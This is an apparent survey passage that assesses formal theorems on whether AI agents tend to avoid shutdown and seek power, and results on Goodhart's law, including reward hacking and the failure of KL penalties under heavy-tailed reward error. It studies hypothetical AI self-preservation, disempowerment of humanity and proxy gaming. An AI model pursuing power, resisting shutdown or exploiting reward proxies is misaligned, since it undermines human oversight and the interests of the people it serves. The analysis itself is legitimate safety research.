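Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem counts rearrangements of a reward function, and Thorstad argues that this count is "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. One of his imaginary agents values shutdown at 3, more than anything else it could choose, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would produce an agent that stays on, but this matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements, for instance after slightly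 different training.

Thorstad's own values are a counterexample. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts. With 99 crimes on the list, helping would have the highest value in one assignment out of a hundred. But a longer list of possible crimes is no reason to think Thorstad is more likely to harm her.

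The target here is the bridge claim, in particular the idea that we can infer something about a share of the systems developers might build from a share of reward functions. Such a count has some use to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses randomly generated goals in this way, to represent ignorance. To get from a default tendency to a danger, he needs the further premise that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that training has removed the tendency. He says he is not sure that this will be hard. Thorstad objects that AI designers do not choose at random, and that a theorem which ignores their choices shows at most that they should use some judgment.

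In the informal argument, Omohundro's robot has exactly the goal its designers intended, and that goal already favours staying on. Turner gave a similar reason in his discussion with Ngo. The reward functions that people actually write tend to favour more points over fewer and let agents earn points repeatedly, so an agent that pursues them has an incentive to keep itself safe. The objection to counting does not affect this kind of reason, which does not depend on shuffling goals.

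The example of the old lady also suggests a separate objection, which does bear on the informal argument. A highly capable system might have learned to care about people, as most humans do, and then a wish to stay switched on would have to compete with better motives. Thorstad has good evidence that such a system would have moral understanding, since existing systems can reproduce a wide range of humanlike moral judgments. On moral motivation, he says only that anyone who expects it to be missing has to argue for that. This is fair, but the same goes for anyone who expects it to be present, and counting reward functions doesn't support either view.

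### Staying on and taking over

The theorem's conclusion about shutdown is much weaker than the claim that humanity will be disempowered, and Thorstad calls the move from one to the other "premise shifting". To show the gap, he sets out an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, it will become possible to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and this will scale up until people lose all control, which will be a catastrophe.

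A result about avoiding shutdown helps near the end of this chain, when someone asks why we couldn't just switch the system off. That question arises only once a system is already seeking power, so answering it cannot show that systems will seek power in the first place. Thorstad also borrows three senses of disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the means to build good lives, or people might lose their say in how civilization develops. The theorem does not establish that any of these is likely.

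A defender can reply that an agent determined to stay on has a reason to control people, since they could switch it off. This is a decent reason, but it belongs to the informal argument because the model doesn't represent people. It also leaves open how far the agent would go. An agent can prefer to stay on without thinking it worth causing a catastrophe, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

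This objection therefore challenges the half of the bridge claim that links the model's result to the feared behaviour. Part of it also applies to the informal argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom too have to get from "would rather stay on" to "would do terrible harm to stay on". Thorstad's bank example showed that this step is much harder to make for agents with a mixture of values than for the pi calculator.

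The older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does include resources and a region where people might live, so Thorstad answers it differently. He says we already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well, and that it would be surprising only if agents who do care about humanity sacrificed it. In the model, a number fixed from outside sets how much the agent cares about each region. Designers could make the number for the human region large, and the agent would then move resources there.

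That is only half an answer, because a large number shows only that the agent cares a lot about the region, not that it wants the right things for it. In the toy universe of bits, an agent that cares about a region fills it with 1s, whatever pattern the inhabitants wanted. Thorstad is right, though, that the theorems give no reason to expect a mismatch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares supply that reason separately, when they write that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

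### Dreamland

In the most ingenious objection, Thorstad accepts the theorem and applies it. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If we replace Off in the three-ending example with k Dreamland states, and let the agent settle in whichever it likes best, there are k + 2 final states, counting A and B. The top reward falls in Dreamland in k/(k + 2) of the arrangements. With k = 1 this is the original example. The share rises to half when k = 2, 90% when k = 18, and 99% when k = 198. The reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown therefore implies that, when k is large, nearly all of them should enter Dreamland and stay there forever.

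Defenders can respond in two ways, and Thorstad argues that both weaken their case. They can accept the result, but then the danger has an easy fix, because developers only need to tell their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally, an answer for which he has considerable sympathy. But if 198 harmless states count for little more than one, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents do, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of whether they would avoid it.

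Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, describes counterexamples that refute a conclusion without contradicting any of the stated premises. In such cases, the argument must have relied on a hidden premise, which the counterexample also refutes. Dreamland fits this pattern. It can meet every condition that Turner and colleagues list, yet hardly anyone would expect a real agent to behave as the count suggests. The hidden premise is that separate states in the model stand for outcomes that an agent might value quite differently.

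The second answer is surely better, but it shares a drawback with the defense offered by a pupil in Lakatos's classroom, who protects the formula by saying that the cube with a hollow is not really a polyhedron. A defender who says that 198 ways of counting sheep are not really 198 states has a stronger case than the pupil, but the result again depends on how finely the model divides the final states, and the theorem does not determine which differences an agent would care about.

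The chess robot example doesn't have this problem. There is no chess in Dreamland, so being there is as bad for the robot as being switched off, however many states Dreamland has. The informal argument depends on what the goal is about, and most goals that people would give an AI system are about the world outside Dreamland. Dreamland therefore seriously weakens the theorem as evidence but barely weakens the informal argument that came before it.

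### From the objections to policy

Thorstad drew a modest conclusion from all this in 2024. He wrote that it would be a mistake to think that current theorems provide "strong direct support" for the argument from power-seeking, which will therefore "require alternative support". He suggested that this support might come from new theorems that avoid his objections, or from less formal arguments such as Carlsmith's.

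By 2026 Thorstad had also criticized one of the less formal arguments. He did so on its own merits, in a separate part of the paper, and did not treat the theorem's failure as a reason to reject it. According to this argument, people will soon deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would not want them to have, and such agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but a dangerous system would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything.

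He then looks at the evidence that training produces systems like that. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as it could where they were abundant, and caused deforestation in new surroundings. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. He thinks language models understand what people mean far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

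The point about simple systems is good, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. It shows that the model knows what a decent agent would say. A system with bad motives would have strong reason to say the same, and Thorstad himself says a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us its plans.

Thorstad draws lessons for policy only after making both lines of criticism. He cites the British government's 2023 summit, more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on existential risk from AI, and a bill that California's legislature passed. He argues that concern on this scale needs an equally strong argument, and that his paper "adds new urgency" to the search for one. He does not say that governments should stop worrying. His demand is reasonable, although it may ask for too much. He tests whether the arguments establish that a wide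 range of agents would be likely to seek catastrophic power, but governments often have good reason to guard against unlikely disasters.

Tarsney similarly describes the arguments of Gallow and the 2024 Thorstad paper as "primarily negative", in that they point to a lack of support for the claim that agents will tend to seek power but do not offer a comprehensive case against it. He adds that, a bit surprisingly, their papers show that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalization of the idea. He still thinks there is "something importantly right" about it, and sets out to prove a version that does not depend on the rewards and environments of reinforcement learning.

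## Re-proving the result without the failed assumption

Tarsney's plan is a robustness check. When critics show that one of a theorem's assumptions is false, someone can drop that assumption and try to derive the result again. If the derivation succeeds, the result did not need the assumption, and the critics have found only a local counterexample.

### Robustness in population biology

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) is the best-known defence of this method. Levins pointed out that even flexible models contain artificial assumptions, so one can always wonder whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on its simplifications. He proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption, a method he summed up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models lead to similar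 results, he called the result a robust theorem.

One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it first with two kinds of environment and then with a continuous range of them. In both models he calculated which population would be best adapted and ignored genetics, and he admitted that evolution might not move real populations in that direction. He therefore built a third model with an explicit rule of inheritance, and it gave much the same result. The power-seeking case is similar because critics also doubted that real systems reach the optimum.

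Levins also described two models that share a result that isn't robust. In both, species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. He traced the agreement to an unintended feature of both models, which is that a high rate of increase also makes an overlarge population crash faster. This may not be true of real species. Adding predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. If the rate of increase is r, the environment can support K animals, and predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 animals when r = 0.2 and 800 when r = 0.5.

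Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, turned this kind of problem into a general objection. If all the models are false, they may agree because of something they share rather than something about the world, so models that share a false assumption do not confirm one another. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, replied that in evolutionary genetics the method provides "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

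The power-seeking case requires only a modest use of the method, one that both sides could probably accept. If the result can be proved without assuming optimality, it doesn't depend on that assumption. Whether it applies to real AI systems depends on the assumptions that remain in the new proof.

### Redirecting the choice

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to extend the 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues to learned policies. They replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as the reward function, changes what it chooses.

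Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable parameter θ, and A and B are two sets of outcomes. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging θ that turn any setting favouring A into one favouring B, and the settings they produce are all different. By counting, at least n times as many rearrangements of any θ favour B as favour A. The 2021 theorem uses the same exchange argument, but this version doesn't depend on why the procedure chooses as it does.

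Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three final outcomes: the player dies to a ghost, gets a cherry or gets an apple. One procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1, so the player survives for the other five numbers even though the procedure has no goals. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

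In an earlier essay, Turner had tried the idea on satisficers, agents that choose at random among all the options that are good enough. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order, and that 5 is good enough. In four of the six orders, dying is one of the two acceptable outcomes, so the agent survives half the time. In the other two, it always survives. Its average chance of survival is two-thirds, the same as for an agent that always picks the best outcome or one that always picks the worst. This matters because telling an agent to settle for "good enough" is a natural first idea for making it safer.

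However, the same theorem can predict survival or death, depending on what the parameter controls. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They imagine that only one of the player's five possible first actions, climbing down a ladder, keeps it alive. An agent that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward will choose one of the other four, and die, for four-fifths of the rearrangements. An agent that picks a final outcome and then works towards it will usually climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive.

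Their argument about trained systems is less formal. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so changing the rewards for items can't send it anywhere else. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the agent it trains stays in the first room for the key there, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards will send the agent out to get the sword. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward settings.

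The first half of this is plausible, since a training method is more useful if it can produce agents for many tasks. The second half depends on the kind of training. Turner pointed out in his earlier essay that a system trained to imitate people is biased towards doing what people do, and that no utility function redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that their results do not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

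### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address a different problem, which is that training shapes an agent's goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and they consider only goals under which everything it did in training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end.

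The agent then meets a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or carry on. If a compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice, we can construct another goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could instead reach and keep returning to. The new goal is also compatible, because neither state appeared in training. Under this goal, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly by carrying on, while shutdown gives the smaller one only once, so carrying on is better. If n states can be swapped in this way, carrying on is the better choice for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

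The swap works only if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If the agent arrives at the state on its third step and then stays there, its discounted visits add up to γ² + γ³ + …, which must be greater than 1. This sum is 8.1 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.5 when γ is 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible ones.
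- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it met in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model. An agent that valued being off at 5 and everything else at 1 would still keep running when γ is 0.9, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 after discounting. If rewards could be negative, the same rule could favour shutdown, because shutting down would end the losses. The proof also seems to need an unlisted condition, that the agent could not have reached the new states during training by acting differently. Otherwise a swap could make some untried action better than what the agent did, and the new goal would no longer fit the training.

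This model deals with the objection that an agent may not learn the reward it was trained on, but it still assumes that the agent makes the best possible choice for whatever goal it has learned.

### Decision trees and absolute power

Tarsney also keeps an ideal agent, but he drops the discounted rewards and the special environments. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It can value the outcomes in any way, and it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the outcomes. It has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

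In the simplest case, one option gives the agent every lottery that another option does, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated utilities is then more likely to choose the first option than the second. If the first option extends the range of available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can do something other than nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney admits that these results are fairly elementary.

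Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because each one rules out something that another leaves open. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12. An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second option, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose unless we know more about where their goals come from.

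This problem mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximizers would find that tempting, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required giving up a lot. If AI systems will instead be more like powerful people today, who have rivals and a lot to lose, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do. This is probably the most useful result of the four, because it makes the dispute depend partly on how much power an AI system could realistically get.

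But even absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, need not come at anyone else's expense. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the proof to future work.

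### Three biases

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked much the same question and reached a more negative answer. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that its desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect Sia to like one possible world more than another. He also assumes that we learn nothing about how much Sia likes other worlds from how much it likes one, an assumption Tarsney does not make.

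In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. A single decision has no later stage at which a better position could help, which limits how much this result counts against the thesis. When Gallow adds more options and later stages, he finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.) He finds no general bias towards survival, better cognition, better technology or more resources.

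An agent could favour having more choices without favouring survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, Sia will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

The biases can also conflict. When a reader of his draft asked about plans that seek power, Gallow replied that there are more such plans but that they also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The coin flips in the random-ghost example had a mild effect of this kind, and more uncertainty brings the odds closer to even. Suppose that shutting down leads to one known world, that staying on offers two plans, and that the values of all the worlds are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If each plan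 is equally likely to lead to any of ten worlds of its own, the probability that Sia prefers to stay on is about 57%. With a hundred worlds per plan, it is about 52%.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival largely because they count outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that an agent that stays alive and does nothing gets the same lottery as one that dies. In Gallow's main model, these are different worlds, because Sia might care which one happens. The same issue of how to count outcomes came up with Pac-Man's final screens.

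Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". He thinks it is unclear whether the three biases would lead an agent to harm people, and he calls for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want.

### The assumption that all four keep

| Work | Setting | Dropped | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | Decision procedures with an adjustable parameter | Optimal choice | Equal counting of rearrangements | If n rearrangements redirect the choice, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes |
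| Krakovna and Kramar | A trained agent that can shut down in a new situation | The assumption that the agent pursues its training reward | Optimal choice; a random draw from the compatible goals | At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown |
| Tarsney | Finite decision trees | Rewards added up over time; special environments | Optimal choice; random utilities that favour no outcome | Agents tend to choose power where options can be ranked by it, above all near-absolute power |
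| Gallow | Single decisions and sequences of decisions | Rewards added up over time; special environments | Optimal choice; random, independent desires | Three biases, none of them towards resources or survival as such |

Only Turner and Tadepalli avoid assuming an ideal agent, so the case that power-seeking doesn't require optimality depends mainly on their theorem. All four works start by treating every outcome as equally likely to be wanted, except where Krakovna and Kramar let training determine this. Thorstad attacked this assumption when he objected to counting rearranged rewards. Proving more theorems that rely on it does nothing to defend it, as Orzack and Sober warned.

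Gallow and Tarsney both acknowledge this. Gallow says it is a fair concern that an AI system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

Turner came to think the problem was fatal. In his 2024 essay against the counting argument for scheming, he wrote, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", and gave his two power-seeking papers as examples. The essay explains what is wrong with such arguments using a neural network trained on 992 addition problems. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

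This most affects Krakovna and Kramar's model, as their CoinRun example shows. Most goals that fit CoinRun's training assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar levels, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal would act arbitrarily there. The real agents consistently ran to the end of the level, which is good evidence against the assumption that training picks a goal at random. It is no evidence that such an agent would accept shutdown. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a capable agent that wants to reach the end of the level has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off.

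Turner's verdict of "irrelevant" is right if the question is how likely a particular trained system is to seek power. None of these theorems can be used to estimate that likelihood, because it depends on which goals training produces. But the verdict is too strong if the question is whether a critic can dismiss the worry because trained systems are not optimal. That objection assumes that only optimal agents would seek power, and the satisficer that survives as often as the maximizer is a counterexample.

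Together, the four works support the claim that if an agent chooses between futures by how they turn out, and nobody knows what it wants, we should expect it to lean towards keeping its options open. This tendency may be slight when the agent's plans are risky or its options are hard to compare, and it is much stronger when the agent could gain near-absolute power.

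## Goodhart results: finding the assumption that decides the outcome

Power-seeking theorems mostly have similar conclusions because they share an assumption about goals, but theorems about Goodhart's law can have opposite ones. In some, optimizing a proxy ruins everything else people care about, while in others people can optimize the proxy as hard as they like. These theorems don't contradict one another, because they start from different assumptions, and usually one or two of those assumptions decide the result. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which ones reverse the conclusion.

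Suppose a funder ranks thousands of proposals by a score, which is each proposal's true value plus an error. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. In one case the error has the same distribution. In the other, the error is 100 with probability 1%, perhaps because of a slipped decimal point, and otherwise zero.

| Proposals funded | Mean value, normal error | Mean value, rare huge error |
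|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% by score | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1.75 |

With normal error, stricter selection always helps. With the rare error, the top 10% is excellent because nine in ten of its members are there on merit, but the top 1% consists entirely of proposals with slipped decimal points and is no better than a random draw. The rare error is an imperfect stand-in for what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which extreme values are not very rare. It cannot exceed 100, so once every remaining proposal has an error of 100, stricter selection picks on value again, as the last row shows. A true heavy tail has no largest error, so this recovery may not happen.

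### Attributes that nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches one of the bleaker conclusions. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

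If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, and raise the proxy. A second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, the terms of each trade must worsen the further it goes, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low.

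Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best arrangement is 5 of each, a total of 20. A robot that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality will finish with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, a total of 14.1. People lose if they started with 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16, but gain if they started with 2 of everything. If the limit applied to the plain sum instead of the squares, a robot that started at the limit would do no harm, because each unit of well-being it gave up would add a unit of revenue.

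Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found changes to their model that reverse the result. If the robot holds constant the attributes that the proxy leaves out, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. If people can keep revising the proxy, and the robot never wastes resources, they can steer it by always naming the attributes they currently care about most. The first change is hard to achieve in practice because the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed.

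Some readers complained that the model assumes its conclusion, because raising one attribute never makes another easier to raise. A more useful response came from a researcher who used the model to locate a disagreement with Hadfield-Menell, accepting the theorem but rejecting the assumption that a robot can vary each attribute freely. A real system's actions usually change several attributes at once. Many things people value also rise and fall together across the situations that are easy to reach, so a weak system with a slightly wrong proxy may still do roughly what people want. A stronger system will find ways to separate these things, so its proxy must be more accurate. But stronger systems may also learn people's values more accurately, and the researcher did not think it obvious which trend would be faster.

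This is a good way to use a theorem in a dispute, because it turns a vague disagreement into a question about how fast two things change. One reply was that good outcomes are a small share of the possible ones, so the optimist has the burden of proof, but this is another counting argument and has the same weakness Turner found in his own.

If attributes move together, the extremal variant of Goodhart's law is less of a threat for systems of limited ability. This doesn't affect the regressional, causal or adversarial variants, because the model has no noisy measurements, nobody who tampers with a measurement, and no third party who exploits one.

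A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent has an ordinary state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the ordinary state for a very long time. The proxy still rewards the terminal goal, but it also gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20. If M is 1,000, staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step under the proxy. If the agent can reach the terminal goal only once every 200 steps, pursuing it earns about 5 per step, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal and collects a true reward of −1 per step. If it can reach the terminal goal every 10 steps, pursuing it earns at least 100 per step, so the agent does. The deciding assumption is therefore how long the agent must wait between visits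 to the terminal goal. The failure also looks much like the power-seeking worry, since the agent stays at the instrumental goal and never reaches the terminal one.

### Proxies that can never backfire

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

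One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it gives nothing for the kitchen, because it never scores a less valuable set of clean rooms above a more valuable one.

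That verdict holds only if the robot does not act at random. Suppose it can clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. This policy averages 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9, while cleaning only the bedroom scores 1 on both. Switching to the bedroom therefore raises the proxy but nearly halves the true value.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, then an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum of each action's reward weighted by how often the policy takes that action. If the agent can change those frequencies slightly in any direction, and two reward functions weight them in different proportions, some change will raise expected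 reward under one function and lower it under the other.

The result still holds when restricted to policies within some fixed distance of the best, and it does not assume that training finds an optimal policy. The most damaging objection to the 2021 power-seeking theorem, that trained systems aren't optimal, therefore does not apply to this result.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes between some policies, as long as the policies do not all behave identically. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into a function that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the order flips, the two policies are tied, which does not contradict their original ranking.

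A neural network stored on a computer has only finitely many possible settings, so the impossibility result strictly applies to no trained system. This offers little reassurance, because the finite theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists but not that the designers have found it.

A better objection is that a proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues raised this themselves, with the example of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. The robot would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want, which makes the dishwashing proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry about it. They wrote that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", but also that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these rewards are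 hackable, but it doesn't follow that they can't be safely optimized, because an optimizer may never make a change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Limiting an agent to policies on which its proxy is unhackable would eliminate extremal Goodhart among those policies. It would not help with regressional Goodhart if designers learn the reward from noisy data and so miss the safe proxy. It would not help with adversarial Goodhart either, because the model has only one agent, in an environment that never changes in response to the proxy.

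### The KL penalty and its failure

The funder's two kinds of error matter for how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers know that the reward model makes mistakes, so they usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, which they call the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

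KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the base model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the new model does. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that were rare from the base model. Training maximizes the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets how strict the penalty is. Developers hope that the reward model is reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and that the penalty keeps the new model's answers similar to those.

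Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this works. They treated the reward as true value plus error, as in the funder's case. They proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, some policies can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty.

Suppose, for example, that under the base model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A new policy that produces them once in a hundred answers gains about 20 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.08. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, it gains the same 20 with a divergence of about 0.00015. The logarithm in the KL divergence grows so slowly that rarer and larger errors always give the same gain with less divergence.

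If true value has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model cannot have much more true value than the base model. The reward rises sharply while true value stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, a slightly unfortunate name, because the optimization only fails to improve on the base model. One reader worried that a company might take the result as proof that the worst case is harmless.

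If value and error are independent and both have light tails, the result reverses. True value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that value has no upper bound. The outcome depends on the tails in the same way if one drops the penalty and selects everything that scores above a threshold, as the funder does. Kwa and colleagues add that the policies that exploit a heavy tail are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that real training may well produce others.

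They then tested their own assumption on two open reward models, one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards on random sequences and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random sequences were light-tailed.

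Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so the experiments also included a search for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. A policy could raise the reward far more in other ways with the same KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues still saw reason for developers to worry. They had searched only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models might have heavier tails, especially if rewards come from things like profits, which are known for extreme values. A stronger reason came from earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which optimizing hard against small reward models eventually made the true quality of answers fall. That should not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent.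 Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

Light tails make the regressional variant mild. They don't make the other three milder, because a proxy does not behave like value plus independent noise when its meaning changes at extremes or somebody manipulates it.

### When error depends on value

If a proposal's error is independent of its value, higher value can only help it reach the required score, so the selected proposals are never worse on average than the whole field. Strict selection can lose earlier gains, as in the top 1%, but it cannot push the mean value below zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and prove that which one holds depends on the tail of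 the error distribution. Selection can push the mean below its starting point only if error and value are dependent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how fragile the good case is. If value and error are independent and normal, the mean value of the top scorers grows without limit as the score threshold rises. In the example, value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose value is between −1 and 1 and zero for everyone else. These scores are more accurate than if everyone had the error, but the result is much worse. Almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because outstanding candidates have no error to raise their scores. The mean value of the top scorers therefore approaches a limit instead of growing. Kwa and colleagues' point holds even though the limit is 1, not 0 as they state, because a candidate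 with a value near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a high score than one with a value near 0.

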